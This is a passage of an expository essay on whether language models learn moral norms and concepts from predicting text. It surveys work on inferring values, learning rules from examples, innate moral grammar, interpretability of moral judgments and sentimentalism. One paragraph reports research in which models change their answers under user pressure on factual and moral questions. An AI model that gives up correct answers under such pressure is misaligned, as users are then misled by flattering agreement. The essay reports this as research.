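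The assumption is also only roughly true. Gorman and Armstrong point out that Netflix found people's viewing a better guide for its business than their ratings. But viewing is an imperfect guide too, because people also click on things when they are struggling to find what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and in which some changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A learner may therefore have no single self-assessment to use as evidence of a person's values.

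A learner that infers norms from what people say must still make an assumption about how to interpret their words. This assumption is weaker than the one needed to infer norms from what people do, and readers already rely on it when they take facts on trust.

A text predictor can also predict what people write about one another without deciding what the cake-eater really wants. This writing includes sentences such as "He only said that to be polite" and "She'll regret it tomorrow", and predicting them well requires learning how people usually distinguish wants from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in these judgments, and infer that people share normative assumptions. Under the theorem, a model can still learn the judgments, because they are part of the behaviour it is trained on, but it cannot establish from that behaviour alone that they are correct.

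Norms are also easier to observe than private wants because a norm can exist whatever people privately think of it. A colleague who scolds someone for not paying for coffee may have a hidden motive. But by Bicchieri's definition, the office has a norm of paying if everyone expects to be scolded for not paying and pays as long as the others do.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a program cannot learn human values without some labelled examples, which act as the normative assumptions. Ordinary text already contains such labels, because its writers have called many acts kind, selfish or unforgivable. A model trained on this text has therefore had a great deal of human supervision, even if its training is technically unsupervised.

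### Learning rules from examples

Children also get labelled examples, since adults tell them when they have broken a rule. In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children infer much of morality from these examples by general statistical reasoning. Suppose a parent objects when a child leaves toys on the stairs. Parents seldom explain whether they mean that you must not leave toys there or that you must not let toys stay there. Under the second rule, walking past a brother's toys would also be a violation.

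Nichols's answer relies on the size principle, which says that when several hypotheses fit the examples and one is contained in another, the smaller is more probable. Suppose that the narrow rule covers 5 possible violations, and the broad rule covers those 5 and 15 others. If each example is a random violation of the rule, any one of the 5 has a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. After three examples that fit both rules, the ratio is

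(1/5)³ ÷ (1/20)³ = 4³ = 64

A learner who started with no preference should now favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1, which makes it about 98 per cent probable. A learner who started out thinking the broad rule ten times as likely should still favour the narrow one by 6.4 to 1. If the broad rule were true, it would be a strange coincidence that none of the other 15 violations had come up. A single example of any of those 15 would disprove the narrow rule.

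The predictive loss gives the same result. A model that predicts using the narrow rule has a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, on each example, and one that uses the broad rule has a loss of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Over three examples the difference is 6 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2⁶, or 64. Training a network to predict which acts people object to should therefore favour the narrower rule, even if nobody has programmed the size principle into the network.

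The calculation depends on how the examples arise. Parents mostly comment on what their own child has just done. If they would do so under either rule, the three examples are equally likely under both, so they favour neither. A child who ignored this would be too confident in the narrow rule.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, describes how Nichols applies the principle to other moral distinctions. A child who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion intends the harm, whereas a child who sets off a fire alarm may only foresee that a classmate will cry. People foresee the harms they intend, so intended harms are a subset of foreseen ones. A learner who hears objections only to intended harm should therefore infer the narrower rule. Nichols also has an account of how people come to treat some rules as universal. A child in Australia learns that July is a winter month,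 then hears people in films call it a summer month, and concludes that the season depends on where you are. Disagreement about marrying cousins could similarly suggest that the rule is relative, while near-universal agreement about stealing suggests that the rule against it is universal.

People sometimes learn faster than the size principle would predict. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss an earlier finding that participants needed only one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome to infer that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but didn't prohibit allowing it to happen. In the calculation above, one example gives odds of only 4 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most rules are about what one does, and expect new rules to be the same. An innate bias could also explain the finding.

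Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use statistical evidence to decide whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults and 120 children violations of an unfamiliar rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups. Adults and children aged seven or eight used the statistical evidence to judge whether the rule also applied to the other group. Children aged five or six tended to apply it to both groups regardless. Adults and children chose the broader rule more often than a statistical model with no initial preference did. The results support Nichols's view that people can learn a rule's scope from examples, but they also suggest that people start with expectations about it.

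Nichols's learner is in a much better position than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer because it has examples that adults have marked as violations and a short list of rules that might explain them. The learner can use statistics to choose among the rules, but not to show that the adults are right. May notes that what parents or society treat as a violation "isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics". On May's account, many Americans came to accept gay people because they already loved a child or friend who came out, and saw that their attitudes were inconsistent. This differs from working out a rule's scope from examples.

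### The argument for an innate moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, doubts that children could learn so much from so little. The argument follows Noam Chomsky's case for innate grammar, which holds that the sentences children hear are too few and too uninformative to explain what they come to know. Mikhail's *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* applies it to morals, roughly as follows:

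1. Even young children make moral judgments that fit a system of rules as complex as a legal code.
2. Adults do not teach them most of these rules explicitly.
3. Imitation and other known kinds of social learning do not account for the rest.
4. So some of this knowledge may be innate.

Mikhail's main examples are trolley problems. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but not to push someone in front of it to save the five. Mikhail attributes these judgments to two legal rules that people follow but cannot state. One prohibits intentional battery, and the other, the principle of double effect, sometimes permits harm that is only a side effect of doing good.

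Nichols's account casts doubt on premise 3, since ordinary objections contain more information than they seem to. Nativists reply that choosing between two versions of a rule is far easier than acquiring a whole moral code, which includes self-defence, provocation, honest mistakes, negligence and the duty to rescue. They add that Nichols assumes the concepts that make up the candidate rules, such as intention, cause and wrongness. Showing that children could learn a distinction statistically also does not show that they learn it that way.

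Language models are relevant because they start with no moral rules. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats their success with grammar as proof that a statistical learner can learn rules of syntax without an innate grammar. If a base model handled double effect and self-defence correctly, that would similarly show that they can be learned without an innate moral grammar.

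If a language model learned moral norms from text, that would not show that children learn them without an innate moral grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) raises the same problem for grammar, where models may succeed only because they have far more data than children. It identifies 10 to 50 million words as the range closest to a child's experience. Instella-MoE was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times as much, and web text also includes criminal codes and philosophical discussions of trolley problems, which young children don't read. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train models on small collections of text that include speech to children. On a standard test of syntax, the winning models from its first year beat models trained on trillions of words. A similar experiment with norms would be a fairer test of Mikhail's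 argument.

The sufficiency view does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because a system that needs far more data than a child to learn the same thing has still learned it.

### Drawing moral labels from base models

If pretraining teaches a model which acts people condemn, it should be possible to get those judgments out without giving it any labelled examples. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried this with four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which looks for the set of labels that makes most sense to the model as a whole. A typical item reads "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and the label is "True" or "False". The method scores a set of labels as

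Σ log p(label | item, all the other labelled items) − penalty for contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The penalty applies when labels contradict each other, for example by implying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The search starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes a label for a new item or a change to an existing label. It keeps proposals that raise the score and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

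Alizadeh and colleagues tested the method on 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments. It agreed with the human labels at least 81 per cent of the time for every model. Asking the base models directly worked much less well, and the smallest Llama model did little better than chance. The method also outperformed the post-trained chat versions. In three of the four models, fine-tuning on the model's own labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human labels.

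On the ETHICS benchmark, which covers several kinds of moral judgment, the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on common-sense cases from 67 to 96 per cent. The benchmark's utilitarian task, judging which of two situations is more pleasant, was harder. Mistral improved only from 49 to 60 per cent, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 76 to 82. The method works only when the model already represents the relevant distinction prominently, so the results are good evidence that models learn much of how people distinguish right from wrong during pretraining.

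A third test paired 38 statements about human rights with 213 social groups. The error rate was 12 per cent for the base models, 9.9 per cent for the chat models and 4.1 per cent for the new method. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But the method favours labels that predict one another, and the easiest way to achieve that is to give the same answer for every group. The scoring is also doubtful where a right exists in law but not in practice. A model may be accurate when it labels as false the statement that people from North Korea "have the right" to leave any country. All the models made fewer errors when the statements used "should have" instead of "have".

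Agreement with the human labels shows more about opinion than about morality. The Norm Bank is meant to record what participants thought, not to set a standard of how to behave. The people who wrote the ETHICS scenarios were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. ETHICS also excludes cases on which the raters disagreed too much, so a score of 96 per cent is little evidence of how a model would judge contested questions. Some of the benchmark's longer cases come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, so the models may have read the posts and the verdicts during pretraining.

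Coherence also cannot distinguish a set of moral labels from its exact opposite. Swapping every "True" and "False" would not make the labels contradict one another any more than before, just as reversing all of the cake-eater's wants leaves the behaviour unchanged. The model favours the right set because it has learned from people how to use words such as "polite", "wrong" and "true". A base model trained on the books of Moral Twin Earth should produce equally coherent labels that agree with the judgments of the people there.

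## Whether models judge morals, other norms and facts with the same internal parts

The labels researchers drew from base models covered both cruelty and bad manners, but their agreement with people's labels does not show how a network produces either kind of label. It might have separate parts for morals, or it might use the same parts to judge a theft, a rude remark and a wrong date. If prediction had produced one mechanism for all three, someone might conclude that a model grasps norms as well as it grasps facts.

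### Three explanations of a moral answer

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, began with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may continue with "justified" or "wrong". A part of the network that influences this answer could be responding to the moral content, to the word "morally", or to the need to judge conduct of any kind, including manners or prudence. The prompt has all three features, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

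The researchers therefore wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other. "Comforting a crying child at the playground" is morally better than "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), aesthetics (trimming or hacking a mansion's hedges) and evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it). Descriptive pairs involve no judgment of anyone's conduct. One contrasts the harvest after a season of steady rain with that after severe drought.

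Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 on which at least four of the five agreed with the intended answers: 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators' moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

Liga and colleagues then showed the phrases to seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. Each phrase appeared once followed by "is morally" and once followed by only "is". Two sentences came before it, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, so that the models would tend to continue with an evaluative word in either case. A phrase's score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as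 "wrong". The difference between the scores of the two phrases in a pair measured how much higher a model scored the better phrase.

### Copying the output of attention heads

An attention head is a part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. To measure what a head contributes, Liga and colleagues ran a model on the phrase about mocking the child but replaced that head's output with its output for the phrase about comforting the child. If the score rises, the head carries part of the verdict. They did this for every head, one at a time, and turned the results into shares:

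share of head h on pair i = |e(i, h)| / Σ |e(i, k)|, with the sum running over all heads k

Here e(i, h) is the change in the score when head h's output is swapped on pair i. The raw changes would have been misleading. In the smallest Llama model, nearly all of the 512 heads had larger effects on an initial set of moral pairs than on neutral ones, significantly so for 442 of them, which mostly reflected a difference between the two sets of prompts. Shares remove that difference because they add up to one for every pair.

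In each model, the researchers used the initial pairs to pick the ten heads that seemed most involved in moral judgments, then divided these heads' average share on the new moral pairs by their average share on the pairs about other norms. If the heads were specific to morality, this ratio would be well above 1. Across the 14 models, it was 1.00 with the word "morally" (with a 97.5 per cent confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Even without the word, the heads had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they were not just responding to it. These results favour the explanation that the heads serve judgments by any norm.

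To check whether they had picked the wrong heads, the researchers chose ten new ones using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With the word "morally", the ratio was 1.04. Heads chosen the same way for other norms had a ratio of 1.01 in favour of those norms, so neither group was noticeably specialised.

The models also depend on the original heads. Replacing their outputs with averages removed a median of 23 per cent of the preference on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms. Liga and colleagues repeated this with 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, such as "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". Replacing the outputs of the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. When the models had to choose between phrases labelled "Option A" and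 "Option B", the selected heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models, so part of their role may be to produce evaluative words.

Even "judging conduct" describes these heads' role too narrowly. Their share was about a fifth larger for norms than for descriptive pairs about things. But without the word "morally", their share was just as large for pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, as it was for norms, even though losing a raffle isn't wrong. With the word, their share for these pairs was halfway between those for norms and for descriptive pairs about things. A direction calculated from the non-moral norms also raised the models' verdicts on every kind of phrase, including the descriptive ones.

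### How a model registers which norm applies

The models can still distinguish the norms. When Liga and colleagues ended a phrase with "is a matter of", every model gave the annotators' choice of five categories the highest probability for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. The researchers also removed a direction associated with moral words from the hidden states of the eight smaller models. This weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight, and had less effect or none on the other pairs. Information about which norm applies therefore has a small effect of its own on the verdict.

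Moral and prudential phrases usually differ in topic, so a model might be distinguishing them by topic. To test this, the researchers wrote 23 matched cases in which only the person at risk changes, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version 90 per cent of the time. The models judged the moral version more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none.

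The word "morally" did affect the results of another common method, sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large learned set. Many features that responded to moral prompts and not to neutral ones also responded 70 to 99 per cent as strongly to descriptive phrases when these ended in "is morally", as in the one about the harvest after steady rain. Without this check, researchers may call a feature moral when it only detects the word "morally".

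Models can also represent a moral verdict separately from the grounds for it. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) identifies one direction for whether moral reasoning appeals to rules or to consequences, and another for whether the verdict is favourable. The two directions were almost independent in three post-trained models.

### Comparing norms with facts

The descriptive pairs in the study by Liga and colleagues still contrast a better situation with a worse one. Steady rain, for example, is better for a harvest than drought. A comparison with plain facts would need pairs such as "Vienna is in Austria" and "Vienna is in Australia", where one sentence is true but neither describes a better situation. The study therefore shows that moral judgment shares parts with other kinds of evaluation, but not that it shares parts with recognising truth.

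A search of research papers found no study that directly compares a direction for factual truth with one for moral verdicts in the same model, though one may exist. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) extracted directions for truthfulness and for how pleasant a situation is from the same Llama 2 models. This would have allowed a similar comparison, but the paper aimed to compare extraction methods and did not compare the two directions.

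In the closest study, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked eight post-trained models whether they supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which the hidden states varied most. They then did the same for simple facts about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b". When they scored the hidden states for the alphabet questions along both directions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.999, depending on the model.

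The directions themselves were much less alike, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.80. Quite different directions can still put hidden states in nearly the same order if the states vary mainly in one way. For example, houses on a straight road running north-east come in the same order whether you sort them by how far north or how far east they are, although north and east are at right angles.

The shared signal also seems to mark agreement rather than truth. In seven of the eight models, it predicted the model's own answer better than the correct one. Gemma 2 9B got only 51 per cent of the alphabet questions right. The signal perfectly separated the model's "right" answers from its "wrong" answers, but scored a random true statement above a random false one only 71 per cent of the time. A single signal for agreeing, whether with a policy or with a fact, is less surprising than a single signal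 for goodness and truth. When Lu and colleagues steered a model towards the answer that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it justified this by writing that "i" comes before "h".

Agreeing with a moral sentence is also different from approving of the act it describes. Most people agree with the sentence "Stealing is wrong" but disapprove of stealing. The truth probes that transferred from facts to everyday ethics in earlier work are therefore evidence about accepting moral sentences, while the heads Liga and colleagues studied concern verdicts on acts and events. A better test would use true and false sentences about both good and bad events.

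Some findings suggest that models handle moral and factual questions differently. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), researchers pressed nine models to change their answers. On factual questions, the models followed pressure towards the benchmark's answer 40.2 per cent of the time and pressure away from it 31.8 per cent of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. More capable models were better at distinguishing between the two kinds of pressure on factual questions, but not on moral ones. They may have firmer knowledge of facts to compare with the user's suggestion, or the benchmark's moral answers may be more open to dispute.

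Models can also separate what people accept from what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), the direction that distinguished what people in a past era believed from what they would have considered false was nearly at right angles to the direction for truth. If norms work similarly, a model could represent what a society approves of separately from what the model itself agrees with.

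### Moral distinctions before and after post-training

Lu and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results do not separate the effect of predictive training from that of post-training. Yu and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They tested their directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five moral categories scored differently from a baseline of ordinary social norms, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The distinctions were therefore present before post-training, although the scores overlapped considerably.

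This is compatible with some heads treating all norms alike, because a network can represent whether something is a matter of fairness or etiquette while using shared parts to produce the verdict. Liga and colleagues also found that the effect was divided among heads in much the same way before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the two versions of each model on the initial moral pairs.

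Post-training affected the moral directions differently in different models. It made care stand out more in Llama 3.1 8B (by 0.35 standard deviations) and sanctity stand out more in Mistral 7B (by 0.25), but it made all five moral categories stand out less in Qwen2.5 7B. It also made the smaller Llama and Mistral models easier to steer along the moral directions, and the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. Post-training can therefore strengthen or weaken the moral directions a model learned through prediction, depending on the methods developers use.

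Researchers have also asked whether the moral categories are aspects of a single moral direction. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported one such direction in BERT, an early language model, but several in another model. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six categories (the five above and liberty) in the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model. Each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic.

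The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and topic, was 0.013. The moral directions are therefore mostly distinct but have something in common. The common part might reflect emotion rather than morality, because moral sentences tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional sentences without moral content.

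The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects how similar the probes appear. When all six non-moral probes used the same pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, because each probe had partly learned to recognise that pool. Matching every sentence with its own neutral version avoids this.

Moral dilemmas were not simply combinations of the separate categories. One dilemma, in which a nurse broke protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, set care against authority. On average, the directions for the two conflicting categories accounted for only about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4 per cent for two unrelated categories.

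### The order in which distinctions appear

OLMo-2's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so researchers can see when a distinction first appears. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested 37 copies, from the untrained network to step 36,000, and counted a distinction as present once probes averaged 70 per cent accuracy across the model's 16 layers.

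| Distinction | Example | First present at step | Accuracy using words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 1,000 | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning from context | lied to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother | about 5,000 | 63% |
| Syntax | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 | 59% |

Reblitz-Richardson warns that the distinctions appeared in order of how well a simple classifier could detect them when it saw only which words a sentence contained (last column), with the easiest first. The order therefore may not show that the model learns morals before grammar. The step at which the context distinction appeared also varied, from 4,000 to 7,000, depending on how the sentences were divided into training and test sets.

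A transfer test gives better evidence that the model uses context. It used four kinds of sentences, in which the moral difference depended on the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles involved. For example, a judge might accept a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. In the fully trained model, the probe was right 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.8 per cent for a classifier that used only the words. The probe's accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the untrained network to about 82 per cent by step 9,000, so prediction teaches the model fairly early in training to combine an act with its circumstances.

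### One objective and many mechanisms

A single objective need not produce a single mechanism, because the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities. Suppose one network adds an act's harm x and its rudeness y into a single badness score, z = x + y, and uses z to raise the odds of the word "wrong". Another network never combines x and y into a score, but each raises the odds by as much as it does in the first network. The two networks make identical predictions for every text, so they have identical losses.

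Whether training produces shared or separate parts depends on the network's size, its starting parameters and the data. Sharing saves room when two kinds of judgment lead to the same words, as verdicts on theft and rudeness often do. Tense and topic have less in common, and their directions in OLMo-2 were nearly perpendicular, although both came from the same predictive training. Even judgments that sound alike can be represented separately. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the direction for factual correctness was roughly independent of, or even partly opposed to, the direction for whether a sentence has a plausible ending. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that "true" and "false" were not exact opposites in 16 models.

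Data can also change how a model encodes a distinction without changing how well a probe detects it. Reblitz-Richardson gave copies of an early OLMo-2 further training on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on the writings of Charles Darwin. Probes for moral content were about 75 per cent accurate in all three. But when he added random noise to the hidden states, accuracy collapsed sooner in the copy trained on repeated statements. (After a correction for the size of the hidden states, its difference from the copy trained on stories was only just statistically significant.)

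Separate mechanisms are therefore no objection to the sufficiency view, which does not require prediction to teach every kind of content in the same way. A shared mechanism would not prove the view either. The argument that it would runs as follows:

1. A model judges norms with the same internal parts that it uses to judge facts.
2. The model understands the facts.
3. So the model understands the norms.

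The argument lacks direct evidence for premise 1, and it is also invalid. Two kinds of judgment can share a part that handles only what they have in common, just as a phone shows the weather and a bank balance on the same screen. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell exactly what the heads they studied compute. That computation cannot by itself be the concept of wrongness, because the heads play a similar role in judgments about mocking a child and about losing a raffle.

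A model could have moral concepts even if it judges morals and other matters with the same mechanism. Some psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, think that people also judge morals with a general capacity for evaluation, but they do not conclude that people have no concept of wrongness. Having that concept does require distinguishing bad conduct from bad luck and using the distinction in one's verdicts. Someone who called every misfortune "wrong", from a theft to a lost raffle, would not have it. The models in Liga and colleagues' study do represent whether a matter is moral, but removing the direction that carries this information weakened their moral verdicts by only a few per cent.

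## Whether moral concepts require feeling

Losing a raffle disappoints people, but they resent a thief and may feel guilty if they steal. Moral sentimentalists hold that feelings such as resentment and guilt play a leading role in morality. If they are right, a system without feelings might call theft wrong and a lost raffle merely unlucky, and still lack the concept that people express with "wrong".

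The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces the view with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. J., a handyman in a French seaside town, spends a whole day putting a skylight in a neighbour's roof, which would normally cost more than 600 euros. The neighbour's wife cooks lunch for the two of them, but J. gets no payment. A few days later the neighbour talks about how much fun it would be to take a diving course together. J. would love to, but can't afford the 150 euros, so the neighbour goes alone. Most readers feel negatively towards the neighbour and also think he treated J. wrongly.

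### Three claims about feeling and judgment

Sentimentalists connect feeling and moral judgment in three ways. The causal claim is that the feeling causes the judgment. The constitutive claim is that the feeling, or a disposition to have it, is part of the judgment. The possession claim is that nobody who lacked such feelings could have the concept of wrongness. The causal claim could be true even if the other two were false. The smell of smoke, for example, can cause a belief that something is burning without being part of that belief, and a person with no sense of smell can still have the concept of fire.

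A sentimentalist argument against text-trained models might run as follows:

1. Anyone who has the concept of wrongness can judge that an act is wrong.
2. Nobody can judge that an act is wrong without feeling something about such acts, or at least being disposed to.
3. A system trained only to predict text feels nothing.
4. So such a system does not have the concept of wrongness.

The causal claim is too weak to support premise 2, because what usually causes a judgment in people may not be its only possible cause. The constitutive claim does support premise 2. Someone who accepts the possession claim can infer the conclusion directly from premise 3.

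David Hume argued that reasoning alone cannot tell us what is right or wrong. He held that when we consider a person's character without thinking of our own interests, we share the pleasure or pain it brings to others, and this leads us to approve or blame. Hume saw two difficulties with this account. We share the feelings of friends more readily than those of strangers, yet we can admire the virtues of strangers and even enemies. We also think no less of an honest and generous person who is in prison and can't help anyone. Hume answered that people correct their feelings by taking up a common point of view, since they would otherwise keep contradicting one another. A considered judgment can therefore differ from what the judge feels at the time.

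The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends the constitutive claim. For Prinz, to think that stealing is wrong is to have a lasting sentiment against it, meaning a disposition to feel anger when others steal and guilt or shame when one steals oneself. On this view, people can discuss theft calmly in a seminar and still think it is wrong, because they still have the disposition.

In 2004, before his statistical account of rule learning, Shaun Nichols proposed a more indirect role for feeling. On his account, people can follow rules in general, and separately they dislike seeing others suffer. They treat a rule as moral rather than conventional when it prohibits something that already upsets them. Once they have such a rule, they can apply it without feeling anything at the time. A system without feelings could also apply the rule, but it would need another way to tell which rules are moral. Text provides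 one, because people write about which acts would still be wrong if the authorities allowed them.

Some sentimentalists make wrongness depend on feelings without requiring the person judging to feel anything. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to judge an act wrong is to believe that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. An ideal observer knows all the facts, vividly imagines everyone's situation, and is impartial and consistent. If the reaction is an emotion, the judgment is a belief about that emotion, and a person can hold it without feeling the emotion, just as a doctor can believe that an injection will hurt without feeling pain. Learning to predict text should help a model form beliefs about how people would react. Critics object that someone could hold such a belief and be unmoved by it.

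### What it takes to possess an evaluative concept

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke identifies a concept by what a thinker must be disposed to do to have it. To have the concept "and", for example, a thinker must find it compelling to infer "it is cold and it is wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and to infer each part from the whole. To have a concept such as "red", a thinker must be ready to judge that a thing is red when it looks red, so the condition for having the concept refers to experience.

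In *Not quite neo-sentimentalism*, Oliver-Skuse (2017) applies this approach to values and holds that some evaluative concepts have affective possession conditions: to have such a concept, a thinker must be rationally compelled to form evaluative beliefs in response to certain emotions. For example, someone who has the concept of an outrage and feels indignant about how the neighbour treated J. is under rational pressure to believe that the treatment was outrageous. The belief is a response to the emotion and need not contain it. The possession claim could therefore be true of a concept even if the constitutive claim were false of every judgment that uses it.

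Oliver-Skuse rejects the simpler idea that some evaluative concepts are identical to affective ones, for example that the concept of the admirable is the concept of what merits admiration. The account covers only some evaluative concepts, and wrongness may not be among them. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson are sentimentalists about values such as the fearsome and the enviable, but a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that they deny that wrongness amounts to being worthy of guilt. If they are right, a being that had never felt envy might be unable to grasp "enviable", but that would not show whether it could grasp "wrong".

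If the possession claim were extended to colour, having the concept of red would require knowing how red things look, and people blind from birth could not meet that condition. Yet they can refer to colours and reason about them much as sighted people do. Either they have colour concepts and the condition is too strict, or they lack them in a sense that leaves most of their competence with colour words intact. Tyler Burge's example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh points towards the first option. Arthritis affects only the joints, so the patient doesn't fully understand the word, yet he has a false belief about arthritis and will accept correction from a doctor. By the same reasoning, someone who had never felt indignation could have beliefs about outrages by relying on people who had felt it.

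### How far feeling shapes people's moral judgments

Jonathan Haidt has done the most to revive the causal claim. According to Haidt, flashes of feeling cause most moral judgments, and people then use reasoning to defend them. His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding. When people read about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and without harm, they condemn it but often can't say why, and Haidt concludes that they never had a reason.

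Jacobson replies that there is very little evidence that people lack reasons. Sex between siblings carries a serious risk of emotional harm, even if it turns out well in the story, and people may be responding to that risk without being able to put it into words. Haidt's account also has a gap, because people dislike many things they don't consider wrong. The attention heads that played much the same role in judgments about mockery and lost raffles would fit Haidt's description of a gauge of liking and disliking, but such a gauge can't distinguish moral judgments from others.

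Other experimenters have changed people's feelings to see whether their judgments change, for example by having them judge acts in a foul-smelling room. Joshua May points out that such irrelevant emotions have only minor effects, and argues that people mostly reach moral judgments by fast, unconscious reasoning about things like intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on behalf of sentimentalists that they rely less on these experiments than on the fact that people condemn the kinds of acts that make them angry or upset anyway, which would be a coincidence if reason alone were responsible.

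Studies of people with unusual emotions are a more direct test. Psychopaths feel little guilt or concern for others. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders Turiel's questions about moral and conventional rules. The other offenders drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths did not, and they rarely mentioned the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong. Sentimentalists, including Nichols, have taken this as evidence that the distinction depends on feeling.

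However, Blair had expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as mere conventions, and they instead treated conventions like moral rules, saying that breaches would be wrong even if nobody had forbidden them. One explanation is that they were trying to look reformed. In a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 offenders how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even without a rule, and asked them to pick out those acts. This meant the offenders could not simply call everything wrong. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they answered, although IQ and some individual traits did.

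In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for social emotions such as guilt and compassion. The patients were more willing than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain to approve of distressing acts that would save more lives, such as smothering a baby whose crying would lead soldiers to hidden villagers. Their judgments about less emotional dilemmas were normal.

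This study supports a limited form of the causal claim, that feeling affects some judgments about cases where it conflicts with the greater good. It counts against the view that every moral judgment needs a normal emotional response at the time, unless the patients' other judgments were not moral ones. It can't test the possession claim, because the patients had normal feelings for years before the damage and could have acquired their moral concepts then. Psychopaths don't provide a clean test either, because they do get angry. Research on colour could study people who had never seen colour, but no group of people has lived without emotion from birth, so a comparable test of moral concepts would need a different kind of subject.

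### Emotion vectors in Claude

The internal states of language models contain a good deal of information about emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model from Anthropic. They started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Each story had to show a character feeling the emotion without naming it.

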